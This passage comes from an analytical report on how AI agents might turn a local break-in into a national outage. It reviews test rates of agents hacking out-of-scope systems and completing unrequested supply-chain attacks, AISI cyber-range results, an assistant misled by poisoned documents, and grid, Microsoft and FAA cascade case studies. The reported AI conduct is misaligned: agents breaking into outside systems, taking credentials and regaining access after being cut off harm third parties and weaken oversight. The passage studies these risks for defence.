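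### Why test rates do not carry over to deployment

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate of 8% is almost 2,000 times as high. Different models may account for some of the gap, but the two organisations also counted different things. AISI gave its agents internet access and counted any unsanctioned action online. Anthropic looked for break-ins across a much larger set of runs, and in many of those the model may never have encountered a real target.

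The 8% is an overall rate for seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions can account for at most two of the 10 runs, so Mythos 5 was responsible for at least eight. If AISI divided its 122 runs evenly among the models, each had about 17, and Mythos 5 overstepped in roughly half of its runs.

In September AISI reported results from a full simulation, in which agents could not harm anyone outside the test. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, running without OpenAI's cyber filters, completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Neither model had been asked to carry out the attack. The figures count only completed attacks, so Astra may have tried more often or been better at finishing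 what it tried.

Agents probably break into outside systems more often in these tests than in everyday use, because the tasks call for hacking, the usual filters are off, and some agents have very large budgets or tasks that nobody can solve. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs that the company tested. These are a developer's own results on one kind of task, and nobody seems to have confirmed them independently.

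Even if AISI's 8% rate fell 100-fold, to 0.08%, about 800 of every million runs would still include an unsanctioned action. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it applies the improvement from one test to the rate from another.

Deployment also adds a risk that tests lack, because companies give deployed agents the kind of access that the agents in July had to steal. A rate per run does not measure what an agent can reach when it oversteps, which depends on how its owner has connected the network around it.

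## From office networks to the equipment that runs power, water and transport

As far as anyone has reported, none of the organisations that agents broke into in 2026 runs a pump, a breaker or a railway signal. The agents at Hugging Face had no way to switch off electricity. To do that, they would have had to find a utility with a weakness they could use, get from its office network into its control systems, work out what the equipment did, and keep it off for longer than staff needed to turn it back on.

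A fault can also reach infrastructure without crossing from an office network. An operator may give an agent authority over equipment, or agents may disable an outside service that the operator needs. The data centres that run AI use enough electricity to disturb the grid.

### How operational technology differs from office IT

Much operational technology consists of programmable logic controllers. AFCEA, an association for communications and defence professionals, describes these as specialised industrial computers that read data from sensors and use it to control equipment such as electrical breakers and gas valves.

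If malware infects an office computer, the owner can usually disconnect it, erase it and restore a backup. A water company can't easily do this to the controllers of a treatment works, because the works has to keep running. Tim Conway of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says such systems "can't simply be rebooted or patched on the fly". *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, adds that operators have few opportunities to test changes and must connect new software to old equipment.

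Old equipment helps an intruder in some ways. Many controllers were designed when nobody expected a stranger on the network, and some still carry out any correctly formed command. But plants often combine equipment from different makers and decades, so what an intruder learns about one plant may be of little use at another.

Operators usually keep control systems on a separate network, with firewalls between it and the office network. They also install safety interlocks, which force equipment into a safe state regardless of the commands it receives. A simple example is a relief valve that opens when pressure gets too high. If the valve is purely mechanical, no software can override it. If the controls fail, staff may be able to run the equipment by hand.

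Not every operator has all of these barriers. A large power company may have a monitored control network and crews on call, while a small town's water utility may have a control panel that anyone can reach from the internet.

### Crossing from the office network into the controls

In December 2015, human intruders crossed from office networks to grid equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, where they opened breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They had spent at least six months inside the companies' networks, learning how the staff ran the grid. The companies restored power within about six hours, largely by sending people to close breakers by hand. A year later, again after months of skilled work, intruders used software written specially for grid equipment to cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

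Smaller attacks have become fairly common. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

AI has helped with the early stages of at least one attack. The security company Dragos investigated an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations in which the attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks. The AI identified a water-management system as a possible way into the controls, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them.

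An agent acting without a person would have to do all of the preparation itself. The UK's AISI measures part of this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over:

- The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts its size at about 20 computers and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.
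- Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.
- Zero Energy is a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

The April results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the December results from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The exact December counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

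| Range | Month in 2026 | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
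| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six finished runs out of 10 on The Last Ones could be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of 10 runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The December results are stronger evidence of progress, because two models finished a harder test in every completed run, while an earlier model never finished it.

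The failure at Cooling Tower in April is weak evidence about industrial equipment, because the model got stuck on the office IT part of the range. The three successes in May are more informative, but they come from a very small simulation.

All of these ranges are easier than a real network in important ways. In the spring tests, the model started with access to the network, which had no defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had better security controls, but a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no login credentials. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards.

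Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the December result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a more realistic test of the crossing from office networks to industrial equipment. It built an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm, and gave AI models eight objectives. Help Net Security reports that the models achieved all eight and that one of them moved the arm. In one run, a model with no engineering documents got from the edge of the network into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models mostly used ordinary weaknesses that a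 skilled engineer could also have exploited, but they worked much faster than an engineer would.

In that lab, firewalls and monitoring tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, one controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a motor from starting. A person also had to approve any physical action, whereas a real intruder would not wait for approval. Booz Allen sells defences against AI-enabled attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results, and an independent replication would be useful.

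The six months in Ukraine and the model's 16 minutes were spent on different tasks. The intruders in Ukraine had to get into three companies without being caught and cause an outage across a region, while the model only had to reach one part of a test network. The difference in time therefore doesn't show that AI has made such attacks thousands of times faster. But much of the human preparation went into learning unfamiliar systems, and the test suggests that models can do that part quickly.

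Planning an attack is also easier than carrying it out. The security company Frenos reported that three leading commercial models produced workable plans against water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. However, Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. A plan with a missing step may seem workable but fail when tried on real equipment.

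In each of these tests, a person told the model to attack. A lookup agent would need some other reason to enter a utility's network, most likely to get data. For example, an agent that has to report hourly reservoir levels might find that a water company shows them only on an internal monitoring page. If the same system also accepts commands, an agent that gets in to read a number could change something by accident, though there is no known case of this happening.

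### An agent that the operator has authorised

An agent that already works in a control room can cause harm without breaking in if it acts on a wrong figure, a planted instruction or a badly chosen goal.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outside agent must get past four barriers to cause lasting trouble: the separate network, the unfamiliar equipment, the safety interlocks and the manual fallback. If it has a 30% chance of getting past each, its overall chance is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. An agent that the operator has connected to the controls and trained on the plant faces only the interlocks and the fallback, so its chance is 0.3², or 9%, about 11 times as high. Real barriers do not fail independently. A stolen administrator password, for example, might open two of them at once, which would raise the 0.8% figure.

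An agent can endanger equipment it doesn't directly control. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator that uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults and plan maintenance. The assistant reads manuals, incident reports and supplier notices. An intruder tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant then recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A tired engineer facing too many alarms accepts it because it seems to follow the usual procedure. Other software then reuses the wrong information, which makes the fault harder to find.

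In that scenario, a person approved the action, but this added little protection because the person relied on the same false information as the assistant. A separate reading from the equipment would have helped more, as would a limit on which switching actions the assistant could recommend.

How much authority AI has in infrastructure today is hard to establish. Jennifer Ewbank, a former senior CIA official, writes in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that AI systems are managing energy distribution and industrial processes, but she names no operator or system. In contrast, NLR, a US national laboratory for energy research, says its researchers are still developing real-time autonomous control of many small energy sources.

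The two statements may refer to different things. Grid operators have used automatic control for decades, for example to reconnect a line after a fault, and utilities use narrow AI programs to forecast demand. Neither kind of system is a language model that chooses its own steps. Regulators do not appear to publish how many AI agents can operate equipment or what those agents are allowed to do. Most of today's agents in this field probably advise people or handle paperwork, but that is a guess.

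Operators may not know all the ways AI influences their equipment. Thapa and colleagues warn of "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval or records. An engineer who asks a public chatbot to write code for a controller has given AI some influence over the equipment, even if the company's list of AI systems is empty.

A regulator could improve on this guesswork by asking each operator what its AI systems can change without a person's approval, how quickly staff can take back control, and when they last practised doing so.

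### A service that operators depend on

In May 2021 criminals used a password for an old remote-access account to enter the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel for the US East Coast. They encrypted files and demanded a ransom. The company found no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls, but it shut the pipeline down as a precaution. The pipeline took five days to restart, and filling stations in several states ran out of petrol.

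The pipeline stopped carrying fuel even though the barrier between the office network and the control systems apparently held. The company could not be sure at first that it had held, and a pipeline operator also needs its office systems to run the business. An AI agent that got into a utility's office network while looking for data could cause a similar shutdown if staff could not tell how far it had gone.

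Outside suppliers create the same dependence for many operators at once. Three kinds of service matter most here:

- A cloud service may store the data or run the programs that a control room uses. Its failure stops operations only if the staff need it from hour to hour and have no local copy.
- An identity service checks who may log in. If it fails, it can lock engineers out of their own systems, and an intruder who controls it can log in as one of them.
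- A software supplier can send a harmful update to every customer that installs it automatically.

Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk, because organisations that seem independent can fail together through a shared supplier. Similarly, if several utilities use an assistant based on the same AI model, one bad update could cause it to give them all the same wrong advice.

The 2026 incidents resemble this route more than a direct attack on a power station, because agents took cloud credentials from Hugging Face and completed supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation. None of these cases involved a supplier whose failure would have stopped an essential service.

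An operator can test how much it depends on an outside service by disconnecting it for a day, at a safe time, and seeing what stops. If nothing stops, agents that break into the service's supplier can probably cause embarrassment and data loss but not a blackout.

### The electricity that data centres use

AI can also affect the grid without access to its control systems, because the data centres that run AI now use so much electricity. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, roughly 1,500 MW of demand suddenly dropped off the grid in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. That is more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

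A device that protects a power line from lightning failed and caused a fault, according to the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, so the grid had six faults in 82 seconds. Each made the voltage dip for less than a tenth of a second.

The data centres disconnected themselves and switched to backup power; the utility's equipment did not cut off any of them. Many used a scheme that counts voltage dips and moves the building to backup after a set number, typically three within a minute. Data centres drawing about 1,260 MW disconnected on the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours, because staff have to reconnect such buildings by hand. The lost load was spread across about 60 connection points, none larger than 85 MW, according to Bauer's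 *Data Center Event* (2025).

When demand drops suddenly, power stations briefly produce more power than is needed. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators had to lower the voltage. NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a level that threatened reliability.

The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by the grid operator PJM, puts the loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind PJM has experienced. According to the preliminary findings, badly tightened bolts on a power line apparently caused a joint to overheat until a wire came loose. About 2,970 MW of load dropped off the grid first, which raised the voltage. About a minute later, the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to drop off.

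PJM's total demand fell by 3.8%. The operator restored the balance within nine minutes, inside the 30 the rules allow, and reported no significant effect on reliability. Dominion, the local utility, found that the data centres were back on the grid within half an hour.

Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that each building's settings protected its computers as intended. Thousands of devices reacted together because companies had copied the same designs from site to site.

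AI agents played no known part in either event. In principle, they could cause a similar swing by stopping a huge amount of computing at once or by tampering with a data centre's power equipment. Stopping enough computing would be difficult. Assuming each AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, agents would have to switch off about a million chips within seconds to match the 2024 loss. Tampering with power equipment would take fewer steps, but the agents would first have to get into the building's control systems, which have their own barriers.

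People could cause the same swing by accident. A company that shut down all its data centres in one region to stop misbehaving agents would remove the centres' demand from the grid without warning. It could avoid this by stopping the agents' software first and then reducing power gradually, in agreement with the grid operator.

New rules may reduce the problem, though not immediately. US regulators have ordered NERC to file standards for large computing sites by 31 December 2026. According to Wharton, the first set will cover connection requirements and data, but not the voltage dips that a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. NERC expects a standard for those in 2027. Texas has had its own requirements since August 2026.

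### What governments advise operators to do

The main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It warns that an AI model of a physical process can become less accurate over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed.

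Cyber Compliance Watch summarises its four principles: operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a given use is justified, set up continuous testing and audits, and keep people in charge, with AI included in emergency plans. Ewbank writes that the agencies paid specific attention to AI agents in systems that directly control physical processes.

The advice is sensible, but it dates from before the 2026 break-ins and operators can ignore it. Ewbank wants mandatory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure, including protection against prompt injection, a documented way for people to override the agent, records of everything it does, and isolation that limits the damage. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar idea, "bounded deployment", in which the operator restricts an AI system's authority and connections and keeps a way to reverse its actions.

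Isolation and narrow authority deserve priority over human approval. They still work when the engineer is tired or the agent's explanation is wrong.

After the December test, the NCSC advised all organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to make sure they can isolate a compromised system while keeping critical services running. The last measure addresses the problem Colonial Pipeline had.

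Fixing weaknesses within hours is much harder for a power station than for an office. Fixes may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and the equipment's maker may no longer support it. Makers must also find the weaknesses, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that developers of operational technology are short of resources and may lack access to the strongest AI models for this work.

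The NCSC advises taking equipment offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor it properly. That should mean disconnecting a controller from the network, not switching off the pump it runs. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at the equipment maker Siemens Energy, recommends firewalls, separate networks and saved copies of known safe settings for systems that operators can't update quickly. His company has a commercial interest in such work, but the measures are standard. He also argues in Power Magazine that infrastructure operators should treat the 2026 break-ins as near-misses. That is a reasonable way to plan, although the agents were still several barriers away from equipment that could have caused a blackout.

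## How a local fault becomes a national outage

The last link in the pathway, in which one failure disables other systems, needs no AI. A power line that trips because an agent tampered with it puts the same strain on the lines around it as one that trips because of a loose bolt. Ordinary accidents are therefore good evidence about this link. They spread in three main ways:

- Load shifting: when one part fails, other parts take over its work and may fail under the extra load.
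- Dependence between networks: a failure in one network takes away something that another network needs, such as electricity or control signals.
- A shared component: many organisations rely on the same product, and it fails for all of them at once.

### Load that moves to the surviving parts

Suppose five power lines carry 80 units of electricity each, or 400 in total. If one fails, the other four must carry 100 each. They can do so if each has a capacity of 105, but if each can carry only 95, all four overload and the whole supply fails.

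When one of n equally loaded lines fails, the load on each of the others rises by a factor of n/(n − 1). The increase is 25% with five lines and about 5% with 20. Spare capacity protects only against the number of failures the operator planned for. If five lines carry 80 units each and two fail together, the other three must carry 133 each, and lines built for 105 fail as well.

An operator that acts in time can save most of the supply. Four lines with a capacity of 95 units each can carry 380 units, so disconnecting customers who use 20 units (5% of the total) keeps the power on for everyone else. Grids have equipment that does this automatically. Real lines don't share load equally, but many can run above their normal limit for a few minutes, which gives staff some time to react.

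Load shifting disabled much of Microsoft's email service for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. The trouble began in a gateway, a group of servers that connects users to the service. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already offline because of an unrelated problem. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's systems had also moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway. Since July, the servers had contained a software defect that made them freeze under certain loads. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because the tests used different traffic and less powerful machines.

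Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on the rest by about 16%, which Microsoft says it had enough spare capacity to absorb. But with the Teams traffic added, servers began to stop responding at the busiest time of the American day. The system redirected their requests to healthy servers, which then stopped responding too. Redirecting requests normally keeps a service available, as Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) points out, but here it spread the failure, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a separate mechanism that should have contained the problem also failed.

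IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals cancelled some operations and that the Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated losses of about $7 billion. If that estimate is right, a software defect caused losses about five times the $1.4 billion threshold for a Bounded loss of control. Microsoft found no cyberattack and no involvement of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

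The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread similarly, except that the surviving equipment was exposed to rising voltage instead of extra load. When the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, some generators disconnected to avoid damage, which pushed the voltage up further and caused more to disconnect. Within seconds the two countries had lost their connection to the rest of the European grid, and almost all of their mainland was without power. As with the Virginia data centres in July 2026, each generator's protection could work as designed and still make things worse for the others.

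### Networks that depend on each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) analyses mathematically what happens when two networks depend on each other in this way. In the paper's model, each power station depends on one computer, which depends on the same station, and the connections within each network are random.

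1. Some of the power stations fail.
2. The failures cut other stations off from the main cluster, the largest group that is still connected. These stations stop working too.
3. Every computer that depended on a stopped station goes down. This breaks up the computer network, and computers cut off from its main cluster also stop.
4. The stations that depended on those computers stop, and the process repeats until nothing more changes.

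A random network whose nodes (stations or computers) have an average of c connections within the network falls apart completely when the share of surviving nodes drops below 1/c. For two such networks that depend on each other, the threshold is 2.4554/c. With an average of four connections, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before it collapses, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%. The preprint's abstract gives the constant as 2.445, but its equations give 2.4554. The difference hardly affects these results.

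| Average connections per node | Loss at which a single network collapses | Loss at which two dependent networks collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 18% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 6 | 83% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% |

The pair also collapses abruptly. With four connections per node, about 31% of the pair's nodes still work just before the threshold, and practically none do just past it. A single network with as many connections per node still has about 54% of its original nodes in its main cluster after losing 39% of them, and this share shrinks smoothly as more nodes fail.

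Operators might not see the collapse coming. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations of two networks with 128,000 nodes each, close to the threshold for collapse. The cascade went through many steps in which little changed. In some runs it then stopped, while in others the working part of the networks suddenly dropped to zero. During the steps with little change, an operator could easily think the worst was over.

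Backups can make the collapse less abrupt by reducing the share of nodes in each network that depend on the other. When Havlin and colleagues set that share at 80%, the collapse was still abrupt, but at 10% it became gradual, much like that of a single network. A communications company that gives its servers emergency power therefore protects those servers and also makes a sudden collapse of both networks less likely.

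These thresholds don't predict when a real grid will fail. The model leaves out repairs, and it treats every station outside the main cluster as failed, although some could keep supplying their own neighbourhood. It also leaves out geography, which *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023) adds by limiting the distance over which one node can depend on another.

Havlin and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simulated blackout on a map of Italy, which had a real nationwide blackout in September 2003. In the model, each server depends on the nearest power station. A single failed station switches off four servers, these cut off three more, and the blackout eventually covers more than half of the system. The real blackout began when a power line in Switzerland failed and the lines that took over its load also failed, so load shifting played a large part.

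### One component that many organisations share

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that many large organisations run on their Windows computers. The computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. But these included computers at airlines, banks, retailers and media outlets, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *Don't look up*.

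All the computers received the fault from the same supplier, not from one another, so separating companies' networks from each other would not have helped. Sending the update to a small group of computers first would have helped, because the crashes appeared almost immediately.

A backup can also fail when it shares a component with the main system. In January 2023 the system that warns American pilots of hazards failed, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. The same damaged file was in both the main system and its backup, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Flight Disruptions Ease After FAA Outage*. In September 2025 two cut cables disabled both the main and backup data connections for air traffic control around Dallas. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that departures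 from the city's two main airports stopped for about five hours.

For illustration, suppose a main system and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, both fail on one day in 10,000. If both also fail whenever a file they share is damaged, and that happens on one day in 200, they fail together at least 50 times as often. An operator should therefore check what the two systems share before relying on the backup.

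### The nationwide ground stop of 13 November 2026

The most disruptive American transport failure of 2026 involved both a shared network and an overload. The contractor L3Harris runs the network that carries radar and radio signals for the FAA. The company was replacing copper lines with fibre-optic ones and installing new routers, which direct data through the network. The plan covers more than 3,600 routers. L3Harris had told lawmakers it had installed 400, of which 69 were operating, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

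FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the fullest account on 1 December, as reported in WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. On 21 October a technician tried and failed to install a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and he had trouble again when he returned on 13 November. He did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", and the router then set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line.

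The flood brought about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. That rate is modest for modern equipment, but it overwhelmed routers that had been in place for about 25 years. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. At times both the main and backup lines were affected, so controllers could not simply switch from one to the other.

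The FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54 pm Eastern time and lifted it at 8:15 pm, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). Other reports say the stop lasted nearly five hours. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Planes already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled more than 14,000 flights that day and the next, according to Lichtenberg's *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware* (2026). The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

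Robert Mann, an airline consultant, said it was "just not plausible" that one router could do this, according to The New Republic's *Trump Demands More Money to Fix Flight Issues*. Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had caused a failure after 68 others had gone smoothly.

Bedford's account answers much of both objections. The earlier installations presumably did not involve both a faulty main line and a technician who continued despite the fault. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy says the messages circulated in a loop, so the router would not have had to overwhelm the network by itself. Bedford said the event exposed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. The FAA also identified a possible second source, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced a router three weeks earlier.

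The companies and officials still disagree about who was at fault. On 30 November L3Harris said it had found an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that, according to the manufacturer's chief executive, L3Harris had left on a feature that the device did not need. On 2 December Duffy told senators that the router was sound and blamed L3Harris's configuration and placement of it. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he also asked his department's inspector general that day to investigate the contractor and the FAA's oversight of it. The FAA's findings are still preliminary.

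All of these parties stand to gain from their version. Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, so he benefits from pointing to old equipment. Yet they agree that the new device set off a flood of messages that the network could not handle. This agreement is fairly good evidence, because they are otherwise trying to blame each other.

A small disturbance was enough here because the network had little room for unexpected traffic. But most of its faults stay small. Bedford said the network "breaks every day" somewhere in the country. If that has been true since L3Harris's predecessor took it over in 2002, only about one fault in 9,000 has led to a nationwide stop. This is a very rough estimate of p₅, the chance that a local failure cascades, for random faults in one network. An agent that made many attempts, or looked for the weakest point, could have a much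 better chance of causing a cascade.

### The suspicion that AI was to blame

On 10 November, three days before the ground stop, the FAA had expanded an AI planning tool called SMART to the airspace of all 22 regional centres. The $875 million system combines data on weather, flight paths and staffing. In October, House Democrats had asked for an audit, warning that it could interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information. Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026) report in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* that, on the evening of the outage, Duffy could not explain why the network had become overloaded on an ordinary day. The main reason to suspect SMART was therefore the timing of its expansion.

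The FAA and Air Space Intelligence, the company that makes SMART, denied any connection. The network's recovery is better evidence than their denials that SMART was not the cause. The Blaze (2026) reports that the network worked again once staff had isolated the sites in El Dorado and Amarillo. This would be hard to explain if SMART had caused the failure, unless someone switched SMART off at the same time, which nobody seems to have reported.

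Other failures made people more suspicious. Microsoft's outage had begun the day before the ground stop. JPMorgan Chase's banking services failed on Monday 16 November, and on Tuesday outages hit Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency's internal network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It's not fine’* (2026).

On Monday evening Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI," meaning superintelligence. He was relaying a theory from a technology industry contact, whom he would not name, that programs able to write and repair their own code could keep changing it until older systems could not keep up. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense", but Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he named no such program and gave no technical evidence. He also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not a cyberattack. He did not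 explain the figure, and ruling out a cyberattack would not rule out an accident caused by AI. CISA had told him that the incidents were unrelated, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026).

Senator Mark Warner suggested, more plausibly, that AI may have contributed to the outages indirectly. AI can now find weaknesses in so many systems at once that companies and agencies are under pressure to patch them all immediately, and hurried changes can cause failures. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems, though he did not blame AI.

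The two best-documented failures don't fit Warner's explanation very well, because neither looks like a rushed response to a newly found weakness. L3Harris was replacing copper lines in a long-planned upgrade, and three weeks passed between the technician's two attempts. Microsoft introduced its defect in July and released it gradually over several weeks. The explanation may fit some of the other outages better, but their owners have published much less about them.

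T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in such a short time were "statistically improbable" as a coincidence. That depends on how often such failures normally happen. If large, newsworthy outages occur independently at an average of one a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is 0.06%. At an average of two a week, the chance is 1.7%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 58%. Nobody quoted in these reports gives the normal rate. News outlets also pay more attention to minor failures after a major one, which makes clusters look larger. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, called a common cause "very unlikely" but said nobody could rule it out yet.

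Investigators cannot tell from an outage alone whether AI caused it. Controllers in Houston or Denver would have seen the same unreliable radar if an AI agent, rather than a technician, had forced the installation through. Investigators need records of which account made each change, whether a person or a program was using it, and what instructions that person or program had. In the FAA case, a known person at a known site accounts for the trigger, so an agent isn't needed to explain it. But on 2 December Duffy said that L3Harris had not handed over the network's logs, while the company says it gave the FAA full access to them from 14 November. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* also reports that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician.

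The same uncertainty would matter in a real loss of control. Officials could miss an AI agent if they assume that a faulty router causes every outage, or waste the first hours looking for an agent if they suspect AI every time. Operators can reduce the problem in advance by giving agents their own accounts, so that the records show whether an agent or a staff member made each change.

### How quickly services came back

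None of these failures lasted long, although the disruption sometimes outlasted the fault.

| Failure | What staff did to end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| FAA network, November 2026 | Isolated two sites | Ground stop of 4 hours 21 minutes; disrupted flights for three days |
| Microsoft email, November 2026 | Repaired and restarted servers in groups | 23 hours 50 minutes; full recovery the next day |
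| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Withdrew the update, then repaired many computers by hand | Update withdrawn after 78 minutes; repairs took days |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Restarted power stations and reconnected the grid in stages | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain to restore the main grid |

The FAA recovered quickly because its staff could find the source and cut it off without repairing anything else. Microsoft's defect was on servers around the world, so there was no single site to isolate. Its usual tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier, and servers that recovered failed again under the waiting traffic, so engineers had to restore the traffic gradually. CrowdStrike fixed the source fastest, but stopping the update did not repair computers that had already crashed. ABC News' *Heavy travel day starts with brief grounding of all American Airlines flights*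 says that Delta Air Lines had a "significant meltdown" after that outage, because an airline has to get its planes and crews back into position even after its computers work again.

People also kept essential work going while the systems were down. Some British hospital staff used paper records during Microsoft's outage, and American air traffic controllers guided planes already in the air to land. These measures worked for hours or days, but they would be much harder to sustain for weeks, or if the telephone network and the power failed at the same time.

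The recovery times in the table are probably optimistic for a cascade that agents started and could still influence. A router fault stays in the same place, and the router stays isolated once staff have cut it off. Agents might regain access, as they did to OpenAI's servers in July, so staff might restore a service and then lose it again.

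## Whether a spreading group of agents would be noticed and could be stopped

People can stop a spreading group of agents only if someone notices it, works out who runs it and has a way to switch it off. In the three best-documented cases of 2026, OpenAI took between eight days and almost eight weeks to discover what its agents had done.

### Delays in three cases

The day numbers in this table count from the first activity. The Medicare dates are in Australian time, so the break-in falls on 19 June instead of 18 June.

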